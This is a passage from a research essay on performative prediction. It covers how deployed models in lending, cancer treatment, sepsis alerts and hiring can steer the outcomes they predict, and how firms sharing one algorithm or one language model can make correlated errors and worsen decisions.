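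Some steering happens even if nobody intends it. Compared with predicting 50% for everyone, the stable model reduces the error by 0.018. Half of that reduction comes from predicting the existing difference between the groups, and the other half comes from widening it. In a trial that compared the model with a loan officer on accuracy after deployment, both halves would count in the model's favour, even though the second is not evidence of better judgement.

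The conflict remains if the sign of the effect is reversed, so that a low prediction helps the group that receives it. The stable model then has t = 0.08 and narrows the gap between the groups from 20 points to 16. The model with the lowest error has t = 0.067 and narrows the gap only to 16.7, because more equal groups are harder to tell apart. Under squared error, the lowest possible expected error for a group with success probability q is q(1 − q), which is largest at 50%, so an institution that minimises error has a reason to keep people's chances of success away from 50%. The differences here are small because the example's effects are mild. In medicine, where a prediction can determine whether a patient gets treatment, steering outcomes can cause deaths.

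### Calibrated predictions that explain none of the variation

One response to the example would be to insist on calibration and give up a little accuracy. In 2025 Perdomo proved that calibrated predictions are always possible when predictions affect outcomes but not features, even if a small change in a prediction makes outcomes jump. This result covers many real uses that the 2020 conditions exclude. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a student gets that attention.

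The method predicts one case at a time. For each new case, it looks for a prediction at which its earlier errors, weighted by how similar the earlier cases were, cancel out. After n cases it has used n prediction rules, and for each later case it picks one of them at random. The remaining miscalibration is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of n, so four times as many cases halve it. The predictions can be calibrated overall and within many subgroups at once. Perdomo shows that they are also stable for yes-or-no outcomes.

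Calibrated predictions can still be useless. Perdomo constructs a case with no features, so everyone gets the same predicted probability of success, p. The true probability is p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher, so no fixed p is exactly right. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it gives almost perfect calibration, since about half of the people succeed. The squared error is 0.25, so the predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. Predicting 0 for everyone would have an error of only 0.01, because 99% of people would then fail.

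So the calibrated forecast has essentially the worst performative risk available, and the data it produces would not reveal this. Perdomo constructed the case to prove that this can happen, and it isn't evidence that this usually happens. In the lending example, the calibrated model was almost as accurate as the optimal one and did less harm to the weaker group, so calibration seems worth having in cases like that.

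### Generalising from people who react

Institutions often test a model on some people before using it on everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well conclusions from such a sample apply to the whole population when the people in the sample react to the predictions, when everyone else does, or when both do. They prove upper limits on how much worse a model trained on the sample can perform on the whole population than the best available model.

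In ordinary statistics, this shortfall shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Rodemann and colleagues guarantee this only if the share of the sample that reacts also shrinks towards zero. Changing people's outcomes therefore conflicts with learning from them. A job centre that uses predictions to assign training may help more people by assigning more of it, but it then knows less about how its model would perform on people elsewhere.

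The guarantee also gets worse each time the institution retrains on the reacting sample, exponentially so if reactions are strong enough. To get the tightest guarantee, the researchers advise deploying the model fitted before anyone reacted and using the later rounds to estimate how many people will react. The 2020 theorem, in which retraining solves the problem, assumes that the institution retrains on the reactions of the population it serves. A pilot provides only the reactions of its participants, who may behave differently from everyone else.

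In the worst case, drivers in San Francisco follow a routing app's predictions and make them come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area defy them. Neighbouring drivers seem unlikely to differ so neatly, so the guarantees are probably pessimistic for most uses.

Rodemann and colleagues used German employment records to illustrate how pessimistic the bound is. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had at least one changed feature two weeks later. Treating those changes as reactions to a model, the researchers calculated with 95% confidence that the error on the wider population would exceed the training error by at most 0.3. They measured error in log loss, on which predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.69, so an excess of 0.3 would be very large. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.3, and the reacting 3% for the rest. The researchers present this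 as an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

### What the theory leaves out

None of these theorems gives a value of ε for lending, bail or any other use, and the available evidence is mixed. In the Mexican card trial, a difference of 30 percentage points in interest changed default by 2.5 points. If borrowers generally respond that way, a lender would have to charge 30 points more for every ten points of predicted default to match the worked example's sensitivity. Average rates on American new-car loans differ by only about 11 points between the best and worst credit scores. Credit cards and car loans are different products, but the comparison suggests that the example exaggerates the effect of price on most borrowers.

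Duarte and Fonseca's results for borrowers with earlier negative marks suggest the reverse. A five-point fall in score raised these borrowers' default rate by 3.2 percentage points, though a five-point gap would normally indicate only a small difference in risk. Sensitivity in this group could therefore be well above 0.25, and possibly above 1, where retraining on squared error may never settle. It is uncertain whether larger changes in score would have proportionally larger effects.

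The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. But a default or a conviction stays on a person's record, so an institution that withdrew its model and went back to human decisions would not simply get its old data back. Rodemann and colleagues use an extended version in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the field as a search for models that perform well on the data they induce. When several institutions act on the same people, those data depend on all of their models, so one lender's distribution map can change when another institution changes its model.

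A loan officer who learns from experience can get stuck just as a model can. The theorems don't compare the two, so they don't show which would lose more accuracy.

The largest omission is probably welfare. As these researchers mostly use it, performative risk measures only how far predictions are from outcomes, regardless of whether the outcomes are good. In Perdomo's example without features, predicting success for everyone makes 99% of people succeed and predicting failure for everyone makes 99% fail, so both predictions have an error of 0.01. He notes that the same framework can accept a different goal, such as making success more common.

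## Proofs and simulations of medical models that score well and do harm

A medical model can score well and still harm patients, even if the hospital deploys it once and never retrains it, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Their main example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer patients. The centre therefore builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival.

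Those are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving it to the patients who were benefiting from it.

Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When the centre treated everyone, 70 of the slow cases and 50 of the fast cases survived six months. Under the new policy, nothing changes for the slow cases, but only 30 of the fast cases survive. Overall survival drops from 60% to 50%, with 20 more deaths. The AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the gap in survival between slow and fast cases has widened. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

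If radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, the centre could have treated only the fast cases. Survival would have stayed at 60% and the AUC at 0.60, with half as many people exposed to side effects. A centre that chose between these two policies by their AUC after deployment would pick the one with 20 more deaths.

Doctors use forecasts this way in small cell lung cancer, where prognostic scores such as the Manchester score help them avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite this as an example of the practice but give no evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

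### Reading harm from a change in AUC

In the general proof, one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, divides a hospital's patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same after doctors start using the model. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The threshold lies between the two groups' predicted probabilities, so treatment changes for exactly one group.

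Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group has worse outcomes than under the old treatment policy. A model is certain to be self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, as when the model predicts survival and the treatment prolongs life. If treatment makes the predicted outcome less likely in both groups, as when the model predicts heart attacks and the drug prevents them, the AUC is certain to fall. Harm depends on whether deploying the model took away a treatment that helped a group or added one that hurt it.

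None of these conditions involves how well the model predicted past outcomes, so a model with an AUC of 0.95 on historical records can do the same kind of harm as one with an AUC of 0.60. This counts against the accuracy argument's third premise, that predicting better means deciding better.

Since only one group's treatment changed, a hospital that knows its earlier policy can work out from the AUC whether that group did better or worse:

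| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

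In the radiotherapy case, patients with poor forecasts lost their treatment. The gap between the groups widened, so those patients must have done worse. If the centre had previously treated no one, the same rise in AUC would mean that patients with good forecasts, who now got radiotherapy, were doing better.

As with the hospital readmission model, a useful warning can make a model look worse, and even push its AUC below 0.5. Suppose a hospital has never given a preventive heart drug, and its new model identifies 100 patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors give the drug to the first group, which cuts their risk to 5%. This prevents 25 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.41 because the patients predicted to be at high risk now have fewer heart attacks than the others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating".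 If the hospital withdrew the model because of its low AUC, it would lose this benefit.

### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would catch the radiotherapy problem, at least at first. The model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 30% survived.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about a model that was calibrated on past records. Once doctors use it to decide whom to treat, it stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. This is because a correct forecast of 50% survival stays correct only if half the group still survives. Good calibration both before and after deployment, which would normally reassure an auditor, therefore means that the model has not changed the outcome it predicts. The researchers conclude that such a model is useless for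 treatment decisions.

That conclusion seems too strong. If patients with slow tumours gained nothing from radiotherapy, and the centre had withdrawn it only from them, survival would have stayed the same and the forecasts calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and a model can also be useful by saving money or sparing patients an unpleasant treatment.

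Retraining would then hide the harm that the calibration check had revealed, because the new model would correctly forecast 30% survival for untreated patients with fast tumours. Like the lender that kept rejecting good applicants, the centre would no longer collect the records that could show its mistake.

### How far the proofs apply

Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated outcomes for many pairs of groups to see whether harmful models with rising AUCs need unusual conditions. They varied how much the treatment helped and how much its effect differed between the groups. Their main results include only treatments that help on average, since regulators rarely approve others. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The treatment didn't have to work much better in one group than in the other, although it does in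 the radiotherapy case. The calculations don't show how common such models are in hospitals, because the researchers chose the range of values themselves.

The table depends heavily on assuming that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Suppose instead that two hospitals each treated a random half of both groups, then used a model to treat everyone with a good forecast and no one else. In one hospital, 70% of patients with good forecasts survive with or without treatment, while treatment raises survival among the others from 30% to 50%. The new policy cuts overall survival there from 55% to 50%. In the other hospital, treatment raises survival from 50% to 70% among patients with good forecasts and from 40% to 50% among the rest, so the new policy raises overall survival from 52.5% to 55%. The AUC rises in both hospitals, by 0.05 in the first and nearly 0.08 in the second, so the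 direction of its change no longer distinguishes a harmful policy from a beneficial one.

Real models also use many features, doctors don't always follow thresholds, and the mix of patients changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave most of these complications to later work. They recommend the table only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without proper evaluation, and prefer to test new ones in randomised trials.

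One realistic counterexample is enough to show that good discrimination after deployment doesn't prove benefit, so the warning doesn't depend on such general assumptions. This matters for regulation because, according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the American and European drug regulators mostly ask for monitoring of predictive performance in their guidance on medical AI.

### Retraining on patients whom the model helped

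When a hospital retrains a model on new records, those records include the effects of the old model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that predicts emergency admissions. The score identifies a drug that raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it and fewer of them need emergency care. An analyst then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. The drug now looks fairly safe, because many of the people whose records list it had stopped taking it. If the hospital replaces the old score with the new one, doctors lose the warning about a drug that still raises the risk.

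Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score leads doctors to give a patient more care, and that more care lowers the patient's risk. A high score therefore leads to good outcomes, which lower the next score and so reduce care. The scores settle if doctors respond mildly, as in the general theory of retraining, but end up alternating between two values if doctors respond strongly.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an event without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone with a score above 20%. The first model gives the group a score of 40%, so doctors treat them and 10% have the event. A model retrained on those outcomes gives a score of 10%, so doctors stop treating them and 40% have the event. The next retraining raises the score to 40% again, and the cycle repeats. Each new score exactly matches the records used to train it but is wrong by 30 percentage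 points when doctors use it. On average, 25% of these patients have the event, compared with 10% if the hospital had kept the original model.

Even when the scores settle, using them to allocate limited resources generally doesn't prevent the most events possible. Liley and colleagues also construct a case in which a better method of fitting the model leads to worse measured performance once doctors act on its scores, so a hospital might reject the better method.

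These problems don't arise if a score only informs patients of their prospects and never guides treatment, as can happen with one widely known score for heart surgery. When a score does guide treatment, Liley and colleagues suggest withholding it from a random group of patients, so that their records are free of its influence. They also consider keeping the old score in use and adding the new one to it, so that the new score measures the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old one. In a simplified model that was not peer reviewed, this can move everyone towards the same level of risk, but possibly at a very high cost. With some patterns of response, the scores become chaotic instead.

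In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the retraining problem by simulation, using records from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers simulated how the models' accuracy would change if doctors acted on the predictions and the results went back into the records.

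ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If a model had correctly left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged, a 39% loss would reduce that number to about 49 and raise the number of false alarms from 20 to about 51.

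Models can also damage one another's data. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a kidney-injury model, then trained a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it changes the relationship between a patient's early signs and survival. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In Mount Sinai's account, Vaid recommends that hospitals keep a record of patients whose care was influenced by a prediction.

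The study used data from real patients but simulated the predictions' effects on them. The losses therefore depend on how much the simulated care improved outcomes, and the wide ranges suggest that a hospital can't assume any one figure applies to it. The results do suggest that a single retraining, which hospitals would normally regard as maintenance, could do noticeable damage.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

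Evidence from working hospitals is more mixed. Much of it concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and an updated version in 2022. Epic says 731 hospitals were using the updated version by August 2025.

Researchers usually identify sepsis from records that depend on what clinicians did. Under the common Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens around the time a clinician orders both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert could prompt those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, and would then count as correct. It could also lead to treatment early enough to prevent organ failure, and would then count as a false alarm.

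A sepsis model also looks more accurate if its evaluation includes scores from after clinicians have begun to suspect sepsis. The original Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a doctor's decision to treat could itself raise the score. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues, that model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the study counted only predictions from before treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the alert gave doctors in two county emergency departments a median warning of zero minutes and caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

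This differs from performativity because the clinicians' suspicion came first and the model picked it up. But it matters for the accuracy argument, since comparing this model with the clinicians would have credited the model with part of their judgement.

The updated model does much better. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing clinicians its scores or alerts, so it could not affect the records. Its AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 criteria and was no lower when they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics. The AUC fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. That drop is hard to interpret because a separate measure of precision rose, so the mix of patients in the comparison had probably changed.

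Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model while its alerts were live in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Across 227,091 visits in four American health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy by changing when clinicians ordered antibiotics and cultures. They consider this less likely because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and because the hospitals had replaced one alert with another.

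These reasons are only partly convincing. The old alert may already have changed how clinicians ordered tests, and if so, replacing it would not remove the distortion. The sepsis rate could also have stayed steady because the alerts prevented some cases and caused clinicians to record others. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and couldn't switch them off.

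The result from Massachusetts, where the model ran silently, is more reassuring because 0.89 falls within the range for the live model. The hospitals differ, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect, but there is no sign that live alerts account for most of the model's measured accuracy.

A beneficial alert could also have made the original model look worse than it was. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this possibility about a 2021 validation in which the model's AUC was only 0.63. The 2026 study provides a partial check. After the four health systems switched to the updated model, the original kept running in the background without triggering alerts, and its AUC was still only 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's alerts were affecting the same patients, so the check is imperfect, but the original model's weak performance probably wasn't due only to its alerts helping patients.

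The updated model is more accurate, but neither 2026 study tested whether it saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested improved outcomes with an Epic sepsis alert, and that study evaluated the original, less accurate model. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. But the alert and the campaign around it may have led staff to recognise more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among sepsis patients without preventing any deaths.

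## Models of many institutions using the same system

Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's sepsis model, but researchers can reasonably test it in a few of them, because an alert in one hospital has little effect on patients in another. In hiring, however, an applicant who takes a job at one firm is no longer available to the others, so the value of a firm's choice depends on how its competitors choose. A system that benefits the first firm that uses it can therefore make hiring worse when every firm uses it.

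*Monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems that make the same errors. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when no such shock occurs. (Jon Kleinberg also co-wrote the New York bail study.)

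### Two firms and one ranking

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong. In one case, both firms use the same algorithm, which ranks the strong candidate first with probability 0.60, second with probability 0.10 and last with probability 0.30. In the other, each firm uses its own recruiter, who picks her with probability 0.55 when all three candidates are available and 0.65 when the other firm has already hired a weak one. The recruiters make their mistakes independently.

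A firm hiring alone gets the strong candidate with probability 0.60 if it uses the algorithm and 0.55 if it uses a recruiter. If two firms both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list, and one of them gets her with probability 0.70. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the probability is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.65, or 0.84, because the second recruiter makes a separate judgement and has a 0.65 chance of finding her if the first misses her. A test on past cases that scored one decision at a time would have favoured the algorithm.

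When this algorithm doesn't rank the strong candidate first, it usually ranks her last. A firm that knew this would keep its recruiter if its competitor used the algorithm, because it would hire the strong candidate with probability 0.405, compared with 0.35 if it also used the algorithm. So the example shows that both firms would lose by adopting the algorithm, but not why both would adopt it.

### Why each firm still prefers the algorithm

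Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't need a blind spot, and it covers cases where both firms have good reason to adopt. Suppose the algorithm still ranks the strong candidate first with probability 0.60, but now ranks her second with probability 0.22 and last with probability 0.18. The recruiters are the same as before. Each firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
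|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 42.1% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 41.0% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 41.0% chance. Each would have had a 42.1% chance if both had used their own recruiters instead.

In the general model, candidates have true values that the firms can't see, and each firm hires the best remaining candidate on its ranking. More accurate rankings come closer to the true order. Recruiters produce separate rankings, while all firms that use the algorithm get the same one. The theorem has two conditions:

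- If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either is better on average than the second name on that same ranking. This makes a firm that hires second prefer a fresh ranking to an equally accurate one that its competitor has already used.
- A firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is more likely to be left.

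Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms will choose, however accurate the recruiters are. Yet the firms would hire better people on average if both used recruiters.

The proof starts with a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's recruiter, the first condition makes the firm prefer the recruiter. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm using a recruiter does better if its competitor uses one too, so at this accuracy both firms would be better off with recruiters than with the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer it, but they are still worse off than if both used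 recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver has a reason to take it.

The loss is often small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' hires are worth about 4% less than they would be with recruiters. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the recruiters, both firms adopt it and hiring improves. The result also depends on how ranking errors are modeled. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor.

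The theorem therefore shows that the accuracy argument's second premise, that the AI's advantage persists at scale, can be false even if nothing else goes wrong. It doesn't show that this is common, and a large enough advantage would persist.

### Many firms and many applicants

With more firms, the loss can be much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market where each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cut-off settles at the level that exactly fills the available jobs.

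When firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant needs only one firm to score her above the cut-off, so her outcome depends on her highest score. Suppose Alice is a better applicant than Bob, but any one firm has a 25% chance of scoring Bob higher. If the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, then with ten firms the chance that Bob's highest score exceeds Alice's is only about 1%. As the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, although each firm may judge poorly and none shares what it knows. With a shared algorithm, adding firms adds no information, so the errors remain. With enough firms, independent evaluation therefore selects better applicants than a shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is much more accurate than any one firm.

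This result holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that Peng and Garg later found the opposite when such errors are common. Applicants then get jobs because their scores are far too high, and with enough firms, hiring becomes no better than chance. Independent evaluation also works less well if some people can send more applications than others, because each application is another chance at a lucky score.

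Applicants can gain from a shared algorithm even when firms lose, which is the reverse of what critics usually expect. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that a widely shared algorithm becomes a bottleneck, so that the same people keep losing out. But in Peng and Garg's model the number of jobs is fixed, so sharing an algorithm changes which applicants go without a job but not the total. Under the shared algorithm, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. Sending more applications brings no advantage, which could help people who can't afford many application fees. The main losers are strong applicants whom the shared algorithm happens to underrate and who would almost certainly have found a job under independent evaluation.

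Peng and Garg also simulated 1,000 applicants and ten firms with 50 jobs each, and found the same pattern when many applicants wanted the same jobs. So a less accurate system could be better for applicants on average, which is another reason to doubt the third premise, that predicting better means deciding better. But the argument about fixed numbers doesn't apply to bail, because no rule requires a court to release a set number of people, so a shared error could increase the total number in jail.

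### Combining many evaluations into one

Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think. He and Hedden note that human recruiters share errors too, for example by overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with foreign accents. Firms can also stop using a system that serves them badly. They cite a mathematical result that when firms choose freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible total. This guarantee is weak, since it still allows a loss of up to half.

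The most important reply is that a single system could combine all the separate evaluations. In simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, the candidates' true values had a standard deviation of 1 and the error in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.5. A single shared evaluation gave the worst results, independent evaluations did much better, and a shared average of the independent evaluations did best. This makes sense because each firm then uses every firm's information instead of only its own.

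Averaging requires as many separate evaluations as the diverse market had. To reproduce the judgement of hiring managers across an industry, a vendor would have to ask all of them about each candidate, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that this "might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm". A vendor could combine several AI models much more cheaply, but the benefit would depend on how much the models' errors differed.

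If n evaluations have the same error variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Averaging ten independent evaluations in the simulation would cut the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16. With a correlation of 0.7, it would fall only to 0.43, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.42. Firms that each used a different one of these correlated models would also lose most of the benefit of diversity. The ensemble reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that one system must be worse than many, but it provides little evidence about the systems that firms are likely to buy.

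Sharing one set of records also stops institutions from retrying a good option that happens to do badly at first, because they all see the same results. Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most convincing objection to monoculture. The lender that kept rejecting 90% of good applicants had a similar problem, but another lender with different records might have accepted them and learned that they repay.

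Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. Society identified the better option more often when the people belonged to groups that didn't share results. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so they have to try more candidates even with a shared ranking. Firms still hired better when each started with its own information than when all shared one equally limited set, although they hired best when they pooled everyone's starting information. Real platforms may also avoid settling on the wrong option by deliberately testing ones that look worse.

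### How often language models make the same errors

Research on language models suggests that different AI systems' errors are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On harder questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% at random.

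Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also had a larger share of their wrong answers in common, even when they came from different companies. They don't necessarily fail together on more questions, though, because they are wrong less often.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, an earlier study from 2024, found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Such questions could reveal a flaw that the models share, but some may just be badly written.

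In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for the difficulty of each question, and much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared. For some pairs of models, it became slightly negative. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model fails a question, the method can't distinguish a hard question from a shared weakness. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on what the analyst counts as independence and which models and questions the analysis includes.

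Why the models' errors overlap may not matter much to someone combining several models, because models that all fail on hard cases can't correct one another's errors. The reason matters more for the accuracy argument, because if people find the same cases hard, replacing many people with one model loses less diversity than we would estimate from the raw figures.

Forecasting studies have found correlations between models' errors high enough to undo most of the benefit of averaging their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. Some of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. Some of the answers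 may also have been in the models' training data.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of the same model were right or wrong together. The correlation was 0.68, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%).

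The overlap in errors can be much lower for well-chosen models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time for one pair and 2% for another. Building an ensemble of independent models therefore requires measuring their overlap on the task in question.

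Kim and colleagues also simulated how the overlap could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate résumés for the same jobs and assumed that each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been 75% if all the firms had used one model, and only 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants independently at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. The simulation also counted interviews rather than hires, so it doesn't show that fewer people would have found work.

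### A market where prices and capacity respond

Most of these models leave out how a market can react when everyone makes the same choice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose carriers for 50 shippers. Each day for 30 days, every shipper had one load to send and ranked three of 20 carriers. If its first choice was full, the load went to the second and then the third. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity and cut them when they had spare capacity. Shippers could also see customer ratings, which changed as carriers completed deliveries.

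On the first day, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices. In one simulated market, the favourite was the cheapest of the established, highly reliable carriers, which was a sensible choice for any one shipper but not for 50 at once. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same favourite when they were given the same carriers.

The market then partly corrected the problem. Full carriers turned loads away, which gave less popular carriers work, and rising prices encouraged shippers to look elsewhere. After a month, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices had fallen to 42%, compared with 18% under random choice. But average prices rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit, and the shippers' net benefit halved. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, demand took longer to spread out but eventually spread about as widely,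 which suggests that capacity limits were the main cause.

Replacing customer ratings with each carrier's true reliability had no detectable effect on concentration, although reliability in this simulation didn't affect whether deliveries succeeded. But showing how much capacity each carrier had left cut the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and raised the shippers' net benefit from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit. The shippers had mainly lacked information about what the other shippers were doing, which a more accurate assessment of each carrier would not have given them.

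Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models reduced the share only to 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few runs. This fits the finding that all three models started with the same favourite. But the models behaved differently later on, and demand ended up much less concentrated when every shipper used Anthropic's model than when every shipper used OpenAI's or Google's.

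The first-day crowding is probably close to a worst case, because all 50 shippers used the same instructions apart from a stated priority such as cost or reliability. Real firms would have different contracts and write their own instructions. Ezaki and colleagues did not include human shippers for comparison, so the simulation can't show how much of the crowding would have happened if people had chosen from the same list.

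## Experiments on how people and models respond to each other

The first theorems on retraining came with a credit simulation in which the researchers chose how easily applicants could make themselves look safer, and the results depended on that choice. An experiment can measure how people react by randomly assigning them different rules or models.

### Paying people to game a rule in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled it on digital credit, in which an app decides whether to lend to people based on how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so their app paid each person according to a guess it made about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings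 (about $10) to people whose phone use looked like a high earner's, and another rewarded people for looking intelligent. The researchers measured income and intelligence with a survey and a reasoning test, so gaming the app could change a person's recorded behaviour but not the outcome it was trying to predict.

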